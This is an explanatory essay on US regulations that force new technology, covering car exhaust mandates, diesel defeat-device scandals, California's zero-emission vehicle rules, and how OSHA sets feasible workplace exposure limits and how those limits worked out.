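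General Motors claimed that it was already working toward strict limits before the 1970 law. The government had proposed standards for 1975 in late 1969, which GM said it could meet, and had set tougher goals for 1980. In GM's account, Congress in effect moved the 1980 goals up to 1975. Later postponements moved the hydrocarbon limit back to 1980. One could therefore argue that the mandate gained nothing on that pollutant, although the original 1980 goals were not binding, and carmakers might have won delays from 1980 just as they did from 1975. The industry's earlier record gives little reason to think it would have met the goals voluntarily.

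The mandate most clearly changed the timing and scale of investment. Catalysts needed unleaded petrol, but oil companies had little reason to sell it while no cars required it, and carmakers could not sell catalyst cars without it. Ruckelshaus solved this problem by ordering petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel by the start of 1975, and the cars then created demand for it. Toxic lead pollution also fell, although the EPA limited lead directly as well. According to the EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*, the amount of lead in the air dropped by 94% between 1980 and 1999.

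The EPA says new cars are about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants. Most of the improvement beyond the original 90% reduction came from later, stricter limits. Some of the technical progress also went further than regulators had planned. The historian Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, finds that carmakers would probably not have started working on emissions without regulation, but that engineers then became interested in the problem for its own sake. Their efforts to control combustion helped fill cars with computers, which nobody had expected in the 1970s.

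### Engines that passed only the test

Computers also gave manufacturers a new way to cheat. A diesel engine tuned to save fuel tends to produce more nitrogen oxides. If the engine's computer can detect an official test, it can run the engine cleanly during the test and switch to a dirtier setting on the road. Software or equipment that weakens emission controls in this way is called a defeat device.

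In October 1998 the EPA and the Justice Department announced settlements with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo. The government said that about 1.3 million truck engines had software that kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit in laboratory tests but raised them to as much as three times the limit during steady highway driving. The companies admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties and to meet the 2004 emission limits by October 2002. The government thus used an enforcement case to bring a standard forward, whereas the car standards of the 1970s had been delayed.

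Volkswagen's fraud was more deliberate. In September 2015 the EPA accused it of programming diesel cars to recognise the emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds. On the road, the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions were up to 40 times the limit. The company had sold almost 600,000 affected cars in the United States, some dating from the 2009 model year. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

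By 2006 the EPA was testing cars that customers already owned, in addition to prototypes, and manufacturers had to test customers' cars too. These tests could catch a catalyst that wore out early, but a car programmed to detect the standard laboratory test could still pass. The legal limits therefore overstate what these engines achieved, and Volkswagen's deception lasted for years. The cases show that a strict limit increases the gain from faking compliance, but they don't prove that strict limits cause cheating, since many manufacturers complied.

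### The zero-emission vehicle mandate

In 1990 California required a much larger technological change. For the seven biggest carmakers in the state, zero-emission vehicles had to make up 2% of sales there in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy and expensive and gave the cars a short range.

California repeatedly weakened its mandate. In 1996 it dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10% requirement for 2003. It later let carmakers earn part of their credit with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Carmakers won a court order against the rule in 2002, and the state then moved the start to 2005 and loosened the terms again. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate "a good example of overreach", which led to a decade of lobbying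 and lawsuits but few new vehicles.

Hart's review suggests why catalysts fared better. Firms tend to innovate when compliance looks expensive and they can see a promising way to reduce the cost. In 1970 carmakers could start from a crude catalyst whose main weakness, its sensitivity to lead, had a known remedy. In 1990 they could build an electric car but saw no way to make one at a price most buyers would pay. A distant deadline could not make up for that, especially once the state had shown it would move the deadline.

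The later history makes the failure look less complete. California never abolished the mandate, and it raised the requirements in 2012. In 2022 it required 35% of 2026-model vehicles sold in the state to be zero-emission, rising to 100% in 2035, with some plug-in hybrids allowed. In 2024 battery-electric cars, plug-in hybrids and hydrogen cars made up about a quarter of the state's new car sales. The mandate helped by creating credits that electric carmakers such as Tesla could sell to rivals. But subsidies and much cheaper batteries also drove sales, and much of the progress in batteries came from consumer electronics and Asian manufacturers. California's 1990 timetable was about two decades too early, and no one can say how much sooner electric cars arrived because of the mandate.

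### Federal and California rules in 2026

California has since lost much of its power to repeat that experiment. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions in which Congress overturned three of the state's waivers. The waivers had covered the 2035 rule for cars, a requirement to sell zero-emission trucks, and stricter nitrogen oxide limits for truck engines. California sued to restore them. By April 2026, according to Carlson, the Trump administration had also sued to invalidate the state's zero-emission vehicle mandates.

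Federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles depended on the EPA's 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare. The agency rescinded that finding in February 2026 and repealed the vehicle limits with it. The limits on hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which go back to the 1970 law, stayed in force. California has turned to measures that do not need a waiver. It has set aside money to replace federal tax incentives for electric cars, and its legislature is looking at ways to regulate ports, warehouses and rail yards where vehicles idle.

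## How OSHA decides what is feasible

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970, the same month it required 90% cuts in car exhaust, but it left exposure limits to the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA. For toxic substances, section 6(b)(5) requires the Secretary to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health," even after a working life of regular exposure.

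Without the words about feasibility, this would be a harm-based standard, and a House committee had approved a bill in that form. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that Senator Jacob Javits added feasibility to the Senate's version because he thought the House wording might require absolute safety. Senator Peter Dominick still feared that the clause could "close every business in this nation." He tried to delete it but eventually settled for a narrower version that covered only toxic materials and harmful physical agents, excluded minor harms, and made feasibility an explicit limit on what OSHA could require.

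The courts have interpreted that sentence as a series of steps. OSHA must first find that workers face a significant risk. It then looks for the most protective limit that the industry has the technology to meet, and checks that the industry can afford it. The result is a permissible exposure limit, the highest concentration of a substance that OSHA allows in workplace air, usually averaged over eight hours.

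### Finding a significant risk

OSHA used to skip the first step for substances that cause cancer. It presumed no exposure was safe and set the limit as low as feasible. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It said the number of cancers prevented "may be appreciable," and that this justified a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

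The justices struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, but no majority agreed on why. The leading opinion relied on section 3(8) of the Act, which defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. On this view, a standard could not be necessary unless OSHA first found that it would remedy a significant risk. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the other opinions, Justice Powell would also have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits, Justice Rehnquist thought that section 6(b)(5) gave OSHA so little guidance that it was unconstitutional, and four justices dissented.

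OSHA then deleted the automatic rule from its cancer policy. The new first step could also prevent a limit from being set. When OSHA re-examined dust in cottonseed oil mills, medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended monitoring the workers' health. But OSHA did not find enough evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce, according to a Department of Justice brief. It therefore did not have to determine how far the mills could cut the dust.

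### Why OSHA does not have to weigh costs against benefits

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the cotton industry argued that OSHA must also show that the reduction in risk was worth its cost. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to three.

Justice Brennan started with the dictionary definition of "feasible", which was "capable of being done". On that reading, OSHA had to protect workers' health as far as possible. Congress had already weighed the costs against the benefits when it placed health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable. If OSHA weighed them again and reached a different balance, it would be overruling Congress.

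Other laws supported this reading, because Congress had explicitly asked for cost-benefit analysis when it wanted it. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal projects whose benefits exceeded their costs. A 1978 law on offshore drilling required the safest technologies that were "economically feasible", except where the extra benefits clearly did not justify the extra costs. That exception would have been redundant if "feasible" already implied weighing costs against benefits.

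The industry also relied on the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate", which had decided the Benzene case. Brennan replied that if a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility analysis supported 500, the industry's reading would require OSHA to choose 1,000. Feasibility would then no longer determine the limit.

Brennan conceded that the debates in Congress were "not crystal clear", but he found no sign that anyone had expected OSHA to do a cost-benefit analysis. Members knew the law would be expensive. Senator Yarborough told his colleagues they were talking about "people's lives, not the indifference of some cost accountants".

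The industry also had a more practical objection, that money spent on one hazard can't be spent on a worse one. Brennan thought this concerned which hazards OSHA should regulate, a question he left open. He also did not make cost irrelevant to the choice of method. He suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, the Act might stop OSHA from requiring five.

Lawyers still dispute how far the decision goes. In a later case about water pollution, Justice Scalia described it as holding only that OSHA need not compare costs with benefits, which might leave OSHA free to do so. That reading is hard to reconcile with Brennan's statement that a standard based on a different balance would be inconsistent with the Act.

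### The cotton dust limits

OSHA based its cotton dust limits on a study of how common byssinosis was among workers exposed to different amounts of dust. The share of workers with the disease rose roughly linearly with exposure. About 25% of workers exposed to 500 micrograms per cubic metre would have at least the mildest grade, a slight short-term loss of breathing capacity, compared with about 13% at 200 micrograms.

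The industry proposed a limit of 500 micrograms for yarn manufacturing, which would have left the law roughly unchanged. The existing limit was 1,000 micrograms of total dust, which in several yarn-making operations equalled about 500 micrograms of the finer dust that OSHA now proposed to measure. OSHA had proposed 200 micrograms for every process, but it relaxed the limit where it doubted that controls would work.

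| Process | Limit, in micrograms per cubic metre | Why OSHA went no lower |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn manufacturing | 200 | The union's figure of 100 was beyond the industry's technical capabilities |
| Weaving, and slashing (coating yarn before weaving) | 750 | Dust controls in weaving might not be feasible "even with massive expenditures", among other reasons |
| All other processes | 500 | Partly the limits of available technology |

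Some mills had already reached 200 micrograms of cotton dust per cubic meter of air, and 28% of work areas at Burlington Industries, a large textile company, were below that level. An engineer who testified for the industry still considered anything under 500 impractical for the later stages of yarn-making, from spinning onwards. OSHA disagreed and set a limit that the best mills had already met but many others were far from meeting.

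OSHA then had to estimate the cost. Its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, put engineering controls for textile mills at $1.1 billion. Two executives from companies that made dust-control equipment put them at $543 million, and OSHA adopted their figure because it drew on more recent data. With monitoring, medical checks and the processing of waste and seed, the total came to $656.5 million.

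The lower figure understated some costs because the executives had assumed looser limits than OSHA's for spinning and weaving. OSHA argued that they had overstated others, for instance by ignoring the savings when mills replaced old machines anyway, and it treated the errors as roughly cancelling out. The industry called that a remarkable coincidence. The justices would have preferred an estimate for the actual limits, but they accepted OSHA's figure because the industry had not released the data for a better one.

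A large error would probably not have changed the result. The contractor had estimated that a limit of 200 in every process would cost $2.7 billion, and had found that the industry could survive that cost. Prices would rise, and people would buy about 1.7% less cotton yarn. OSHA accepted that some marginal mills might close, because economic feasibility depends on whether the industry survives, not whether every firm does. The justices left open whether OSHA could ever impose a limit that threatened an industry's long-term profitability.

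The contractor had expected compliance to take eight years because suppliers might be short of equipment, but OSHA allowed only four. In the meantime, employers had to transfer workers who could not wear a respirator to a less dusty job, if one was available, without loss of pay. The justices struck down the pay guarantee because OSHA had justified it as economic relief and had not explained how it protected health.

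OSHA expected a substantial amount of disease to remain. Between 126,000 and 200,000 people worked in yarn preparation and manufacturing. If 13% of them had byssinosis, roughly 16,000 to 26,000 people would have the disease, though most might have only the mild form.

### Limits that no plant had met

OSHA had been bolder with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its Louisville plant had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that affected no more than 30 Americans a year. OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 ppm to 50 ppm in April. Days later, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. No expert could name a safe level, and in October OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm, about the lowest concentration that instruments could reliably detect.

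No plant was known to have reached 1 ppm. A consultants' report put the practical minimum at 2 to 5 ppm for plants that made vinyl chloride and 10 to 15 ppm for plants that turned it into PVC. The report estimated that reaching 2 to 5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride by about 4%, and reaching an undetectable level by about 72%. OSHA answered that no company had yet installed all the available controls, so all estimates, including its own, were largely guesswork.

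The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the limit in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). Retired Supreme Court Justice Tom Clark agreed that the plants could not reach 1 ppm in every job, but he held that OSHA was not limited to existing technology and could require companies to develop something better. He was somewhat reassured by the rule's flexibility, since a company that could not achieve 1 ppm through engineering had to get as low as practicable and give workers respirators to make up the difference.

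OSHA's 1978 lead rule raised the same problem across dozens of industries. It cut the limit from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, although OSHA had proposed 100. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the rule in *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), and Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the feasibility test that OSHA still uses.

Under Wright's test, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. These can be controls that some firms already use, or ones that engineers have only conceived but industry can refine and distribute by the deadline. OSHA does not have to prove that every firm will succeed, and it can concede that a few jobs will always need respirators. It must also reasonably estimate the standard's cost and show that the industry and its competitive structure are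 likely to survive. A standard can be feasible "even if it does portend disaster for some marginal firms".

This allows OSHA to force technology much as the EPA did with diesel soot. In both cases the agency predicts what engineers can achieve and explains why the prediction is reasonable. OSHA cannot fix a number and leave the industry to find a way to meet it, as Congress did by law with carmakers in 1970.

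### Why limits stay close to existing practice

OSHA has this power to force technology but has trouble gathering the evidence to use it. The Act requires "substantial evidence" for OSHA's findings, a stricter test than most federal agencies face. In the lead case, Wright upheld the limit for lead smelters and battery makers, which OSHA had studied in detail. For most of the smaller industries, OSHA had relied on a consultant's report that it had itself criticised, and Wright sent those findings back. He also sent back the findings for shipbuilding and car manufacturing, because OSHA had not shown that those industries could install the controls within a year. More than a decade later, six industries were still contesting OSHA's revised findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991).

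*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, explains how the burden of proof affects the limits OSHA sets. OSHA learns what is achievable by visiting workplaces, surveying companies and asking experts, whose opinions also rest on existing practice, so it has little evidence about controls that nobody uses. In practice, it asks what most operations can achieve most of the time with well-known controls already in some use.

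The burden of proof also makes it legally safer for OSHA to set a limit that is too lenient than one that is too strict. Suppose an industry could meet a limit of 20 units, but OSHA can prove only that it could meet 50. Companies could defeat a limit of 20 in court. A union that challenged a limit of 50 would have to show that a lower one was feasible, and it would probably have no better evidence than OSHA. The limit of 50 would survive even though the Act calls for the most protective feasible standard.

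In the four major rules the note examines, technological feasibility determined how low OSHA set the exposure limits. The remaining risks were often large. The figures below are OSHA's estimates of extra cancer deaths over 45 years of exposure at each new limit.

| Substance | Old limit | New limit | Extra deaths per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 100 (fumes) or 200 (dust) micrograms per cubic metre | 5 | 3 to 15 |
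| 1,3-butadiene | 1,000 ppm | 1 | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| Hexavalent chromium | 52 micrograms per cubic metre | 5 | 10 to 45 |

OSHA expected medical checks and other requirements to reduce the cadmium risk further, but acknowledged that the risks from butadiene and chromium were still "clearly significant". In the fourth rule, on silica dust in 2016, OSHA set a limit of 50 micrograms and rejected 25 as technologically infeasible.

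Cost did not determine the limit in any of these rules. OSHA presumes that an industry can afford a limit that costs less than 1% of its revenue and less than 10% of its profits, and examines the industry more closely if the cost exceeds either threshold. In the chromium rule, costs exceeded the profit threshold in 22 industries, but OSHA concluded that all of them could afford the limit. Partly because of cost, OSHA gave some cadmium industries a looser limit to meet with engineering controls, and required respirators to protect workers from the remaining exposure.

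OSHA also sets higher limits because it ignores respirators when it works out the lowest feasible limit, even though it requires them wherever other controls fall short. It objects that they interfere with vision and breathing, are hard to fit and shift the burden of protection onto workers. At the chromium limit of 5 micrograms, 3.5% of exposed workers would need a respirator, compared with 9.5% at the 1-microgram limit that OSHA proposed and then rejected. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* points out that OSHA never compared the harm of wearing more respirators with the deaths that the lower limit would prevent. An appeals court accepted this approach to respirators in 2009. Feasibility therefore depends on both what engineers can do and how OSHA prefers employers to protect workers.

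### When an employer cannot comply

A factory that cannot meet a limit can usually stay open. Under the cotton dust rule, an employer who proves that engineering controls cannot reach the limit must still install those that reduce exposure, and supply respirators for the exposure that remains. An employer can also apply for more time, called a temporary variance, if staff, equipment or building work will not be ready by the deadline. Congress ruled out economic hardship as a reason for granting one. A variance lasts up to a year, and OSHA can renew it twice.

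An employer can also raise infeasibility as a defence after OSHA cites it for a violation, either for one operation or for the whole industry. Wright reasoned that the feasibility limit still matters even if a rule demands only feasible controls, because OSHA's evidence shifts the burden of proof. Once OSHA has shown that the typical firm can comply, courts presume that the others can too, and a firm that disagrees must prove its case. The original lead rule appeared to allow no such defence, so OSHA revised its wording in *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) to match Wright's decision.

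These forms of relief help explain why judges let OSHA base limits on uncertain predictions. If the EPA had wrongly predicted that carmakers could meet the 1975 limits, production might have stopped, whereas a factory that can't meet an OSHA limit keeps running while its workers wear respirators, perhaps for years. Workers therefore bear much of the burden when OSHA's prediction is wrong.

Being unable to afford controls does not always excuse an employer from installing them. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC, 1982), which hears employers' challenges to citations, reviewed a case about a shipyard blacksmith whose noise exposure was almost one and a half times the permitted dose. On OSHA's evidence, a muffler for his grinder and a wooden workbench would have solved the problem for about $2,500. Following the cotton dust decision, the commission abandoned the cost-benefit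 test it had applied to noise since 1976. It held that controls were generally infeasible if they would seriously jeopardise the employer's long-term profitability. But it would not excuse an employer who could not afford them only because it had fallen so far behind its industry in protecting workers.

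## What OSHA's standards produced

In the 1970s, OSHA set limits on vinyl chloride and lead that were stricter than industry had achieved. Vinyl chloride makers met their limit within 18 months, but smelters that recycled scrap lead were still far from meeting theirs 15 years later. These findings come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a rare attempt to compare OSHA's forecasts with what happened. The office's researchers were surprised by how little anyone knew about the effects of rules that companies and unions had fought over for two decades.

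### Vinyl chloride

During the 1974 rulemaking, companies that made vinyl chloride and PVC argued that a limit of 1 ppm was infeasible and would threaten most of their plants. OSHA's consultant also thought the limit was unachievable. OSHA set it anyway but gave companies seven years to install all the necessary controls. They complied fully in a year and a half.

Manufacturers mostly complied in ways OSHA had expected, by sealing leaks, improving ventilation, modifying their reactors and automating their processes. OSHA had not expected an improved stripping process, which removes leftover vinyl chloride from PVC resin and reached the market within a year of the rule. New production processes also raised productivity and largely ended the need for workers to clean reactors by hand, a job that had exposed them to high concentrations of vinyl chloride. The companies that developed these processes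 earned money by licensing them.

The consultant had estimated a total cost of about $1 billion, including new equipment, lost capacity and higher running costs. A later survey of the companies found that the actual cost was $228 million to $278 million. The industry lost a little production capacity, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little sign of financial strain.

OSHA was right that companies could reach 1 ppm, although no plant was known to have done so. If it had set a feasibility-limited standard at the consultant's practical minimum, the limit for PVC workers would have been up to 15 times as high. The companies and the consultant also submitted their cost estimates after the public hearings, so outsiders had little chance to challenge them.

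### Cotton dust

The share of textile workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1% after the 1978 cotton dust rule. OSHA had expected about 13% of workers at the new limit for yarn mills to have at least mild byssinosis. The two measures may not match exactly, but OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985), a review of the rule, also concluded that disease had fallen further than predicted. The improvement was among people who still worked in the mills, and the rule came too late for workers who had already left with damaged lungs.

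Mills met the limits largely by replacing their machinery. OSHA had based its cost estimates on adding enclosures and ventilation to old machines. But foreign competition was pushing mills to modernise, and the dust rule gave them a reason to do it sooner. The new machines ran faster, needed less labour and floor space, and released less dust.

Compliance therefore cost less than OSHA's forecast of $280.3 million a year in 1982 dollars, which included running costs and the price of equipment spread over time. The Office of Technology Assessment put actual spending at $82.8 million a year, just under a third of the forecast, while OSHA had put it at half. Mills would have bought some of the machines anyway, so any estimate depends on how much of their price the analyst attributes to the dust rule. It is similarly uncertain how much of the health gains to attribute to the rule, because competition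 alone would eventually have led mills to install some cleaner machines.

OSHA seems to have been right to reject the union's proposed limit of 100 micrograms for yarn mills. Researchers who studied the industry in the early 1980s found no new controls that would have made a much tighter limit widely achievable.

By 1985 the manufacturers' association that had fought the rule in the Supreme Court agreed with the union that the limits for textile mills should stay. OSHA kept them and changed other parts of the rule:

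- Employers who cut dust to below half the limit could give workers fewer medical examinations, so they now had a reason to go further than the limit required.
- Workers who transferred to a less dusty job because they couldn't wear a respirator would keep their pay. The justices had struck down an earlier version of this guarantee. OSHA now had evidence that some workers avoided medical examinations because they feared a transfer to a lower-paid job.
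- Mills that spun coarse cotton yarn on older machines got two more years. Better machines were on the way, and OSHA did not want mills to spend heavily on ventilation that they would soon scrap.

OSHA also gave up regulating most of the cotton industry outside textile mills. Legal challenges and OSHA's own delays had kept the 1978 limit from taking effect outside the mills. OSHA exempted knitting, cotton grading and warehouses completely, because new studies had not found a significant risk at existing exposures. It estimated that the 1985 changes together would save employers $57.3 million in capital spending and $28.9 million a year in running costs.

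### Eight forecasts compared with events

In 1992, two congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) how well OSHA's estimates matched actual outcomes. OTA compared the two for five health standards and three safety standards. It used published studies for vinyl chloride, cotton dust and ethylene oxide, and commissioned new research for the other five. In some cases it examined only one of the affected industries. The sample overrepresented expensive and controversial rules, so it cannot show how OSHA's standards performed on average. If anything, it should have turned up more failures than a random sample would.

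The table shows costs for the five health standards. They are in dollars of different years, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Standard | Industry studied | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Vinyl chloride and PVC makers | About $1 billion in total | $228 million to $278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | Textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
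| Lead, 1978 | Scrap-lead smelters | $150 million in capital | At most $20 million by early 1994, without meeting the limit |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | Hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more than expected |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 | Metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |

OSHA did better at predicting whether industries could comply than at predicting the cost. It correctly judged technological feasibility in seven of the eight cases and economic feasibility in six. For the lead standard, it was unclear whether OSHA had judged either correctly. OSHA clearly misjudged economic feasibility only for mechanical power presses, which stamp metal parts. It let manufacturers use sensors to start the presses if an independent organisation certified the equipment. No organisation took on the work, because the likely earnings did not justify the risk of lawsuits, and by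 1994 hardly any American manufacturer had adopted the sensors.

OSHA overestimated some costs partly because it based its estimates on conventional controls that it could defend in court, such as ventilation, while firms could look for something cheaper. It assumed that foundries would meet the formaldehyde limit with ventilation and enclosures, although it knew that suppliers already sold resins containing less formaldehyde. Most foundries switched to those resins, which the suppliers kept improving and also sold abroad. The total cost was lower than OSHA had estimated, even though the foundries that did improve their ventilation paid far more than it had predicted.

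Relying on proven technology can also leave a limit too high. Hospitals sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas suspected of causing cancer. OSHA cut the exposure limit from 50 ppm to 1 ppm in 1984 and acknowledged that a significant risk remained. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, had recommended 0.1 ppm, but instruments could not reliably measure such low concentrations. By 1987 researchers had shown that better instruments could do so. The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence that OSHA had considered whether instruments would improve. About three-quarters of hospitals reduced exposure to well below 1 ppm anyway, partly because managers worried about future lawsuits.

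OSHA made the opposite mistake with lead, counting on technology that did not come into wide use. It gave scrap-lead smelters five years to meet the new limit of 50 micrograms. By early 1994 most of them still exceeded the old limit of 200. The only American smelter to use one of the new processes OSHA had in mind went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Another process, which extracts lead with chemical solutions instead of furnaces, was no closer to commercial use than in the 1970s.

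Lead prices also fell sharply after 1979, just as smelters had to pay for new EPA requirements. OSHA tolerated the smelters' slow progress, and they relied mainly on respirators, protective clothing and better washing facilities. The amount of lead in workers' blood fell markedly, partly because of these measures and partly because lead levels fell in the wider environment. OSHA had tried to force technology on both industries, but vinyl chloride makers found a way to comply that improved their business, while smelters had little money for new controls and little to fear from ignoring the deadline.

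### Almost eight years for each standard

OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to develop each of the 58 significant standards it issued between 1981 and 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Development times ranged from 15 months, for a standard that a court struck down, to 19 years, for the standard on construction scaffolds.

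With that standard, OSHA tried to update hundreds of exposure limits at once. In 1971 it had used a temporary power to adopt about 425 limits for air contaminants without hearings. Most came from older federal rules for government contractors. By 1988 it had issued only 24 rules on individual substances, and it expected reviewing the other chemicals one by one to take decades. So in 1989 it issued a single rule covering 428 substances, starting from the recommendations of an association of workplace health specialists. According to OSHA (1993), the rule lowered 212 existing limits, set 164 new ones, left 51 unchanged and raised one.

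Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, challenged the rule. The industry groups said OSHA had lumped too many substances together and left too little time for comments. The AFL-CIO said the limits did not protect workers enough, and asked why employers needed four years to meet limits that OSHA had found achievable with existing technology.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the entire rule in July 1992 in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*. Judge Fay accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances in one rule, but he required separate evidence for each limit. According to GAO's summary of the ruling, OSHA had not adequately shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing exposures, or that each new limit was strict enough to reduce that risk as far as feasible.

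Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the result was extreme. She thought the court should have kept the limits that nobody had challenged. From 22 March 1993 OSHA enforced only the older limits, according to *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a training page from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The 164 newly regulated substances were left with no limits. Under the Act's general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, OSHA could still cite employers for exposing workers to these substances. But it would have to prove, among other things, that the industry recognised the hazard and that the employer had failed to take reasonable precautions.

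OSHA had left another 168 limits out of the 1989 rule. Together with the 212 that returned to their old levels and the 52 that OSHA had not tightened, 432 limits remained, almost the whole 1971 list. OSHA has since replaced a few, including those for butadiene in 1996, methylene chloride in 1997, hexavalent chromium in 2006 and silica in 2016. On this rough count, more than 400 limits from 1971 were still in force 45 years later. Labor Department officials told GAO that the 1992 ruling had discouraged them from combining many limits in one rule again.

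### How much of the delay comes from proving feasibility

The feasibility test takes time because OSHA must study how each industry uses a substance, what controls would work there and what they would cost. Its staff can usually visit workplaces for this research only if the employers agree. Designing a survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least another year.

The feasibility test can't explain why the average time to issue a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s and then fell to 91 in the 2000s, because OSHA had to prove feasibility throughout. Congress and successive presidents added other requirements, such as consultations with small businesses, which OSHA officials said took about eight months. OSHA must also show a significant risk before it regulates a substance. A purely harm-based law would require similar evidence of danger,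 so abolishing the feasibility test would remove only part of the work.

Changes in political priorities also delayed standards. In the late 1990s OSHA rushed to finish a rule on ergonomics, which covered injuries from heavy or repetitive work. The agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office and half its economists to the rule, whereas a new standard usually had a team of about five. Work on several other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the ergonomics rule.

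Deadlines seem to have helped. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished these in about four years and seven months on average, roughly half the time it took for the others. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Congress exempted at least three of the nine from certain procedures and may have chosen rules that were already urgent. *GAO Chief*, in the trade magazine EHS Today, reported that GAO director Revae Moran told senators her team could not tell in some cases why a standard had taken so long.

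The silica rule shows how several causes can combine. At the same 2012 hearing, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that work on the rule had begun in 1974. OSHA estimated that the limit recommended in 1974 would prevent 60 deaths a year. The witness multiplied this by 41 years to get almost 2,500 preventable deaths by 2015. That total is rough because it assumes the limit would have saved as many lives in its first year as in its last, although silica diseases usually take years to develop.

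OSHA issued the silica rule in 2016, 42 years after the recommendation. According to GAO, OSHA began work on the standard in 1997, so feasibility research for the rule cannot explain the first 23 years of the delay. OSHA later submitted a draft for review to the White House budget office, which held it for more than a year.

Political pressure could also limit which options OSHA examined for feasibility. Grain dust can explode, and in the early 1980s OSHA considered requiring grain elevators to clean up once the dust was a sixty-fourth of an inch deep. It rejected this as probably infeasible after only a preliminary study. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, pressure from the White House budget office, and indirectly from the industry, had cut short OSHA's review of stricter options. The final rule of 1987 let the dust in high-risk areas reach an eighth of an inch, eight times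 as deep. Deaths from grain dust fires and explosions still fell by nearly 60%, but nobody knows how many more the stricter rule would have prevented.

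## Why regulators avoided naming hazards, and the turn to the best performers' level

OSHA was slow to regulate toxic substances, even though its law required only feasible controls. The EPA accomplished even less on hazardous air pollutants. In section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act, Congress told it to limit emissions, from factories and other fixed sources, of substances that could kill people or cause serious, irreversible illness. The limits had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health," and Congress did not mention feasibility. But the EPA had to set limits only for substances it had listed, and it chose which ones to list.

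### What a listing set in motion

Once the EPA listed a substance, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 days to make them final. It could avoid setting limits only if the hearings showed that the substance "clearly" was not hazardous. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, or up to two years if they needed time to install equipment and the EPA agreed. Citizens could sue if the agency missed a deadline. But Graham (1985) points out in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* that Congress set no deadline for listing a substance and gave no guidance on how much evidence a listing required.

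For many poisons, regulators can look for a dose that harms nobody and set the limit well below it. The EPA assumed that carcinogens had no such dose, so an ample margin of safety might mean no emissions at all. The Senate's bill would have banned emissions of a listed substance unless the EPA found that some emissions were harmless. Negotiators from the two houses dropped the ban, but Senator Muskie still warned in a summary he gave the Senate that some plants might have to close because no controls existed. In 1979 the EPA estimated that a zero limit for all such pollutants would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the mining of almost every mineral.

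The EPA listed eight pollutants under this system. All except mercury were carcinogens.

| Pollutant | Listed | First final limits |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, beryllium, mercury | March 1971 | April 1973 |
| Vinyl chloride | December 1975 | October 1976 |
| Benzene | June 1977 | June 1984 |
| Radionuclides (radioactive substances) | December 1979 | Between 1985 and 1987 |
| Arsenic | June 1980 | Between 1985 and 1987 |
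| Coke oven emissions | September 1984 | None by 1990 |

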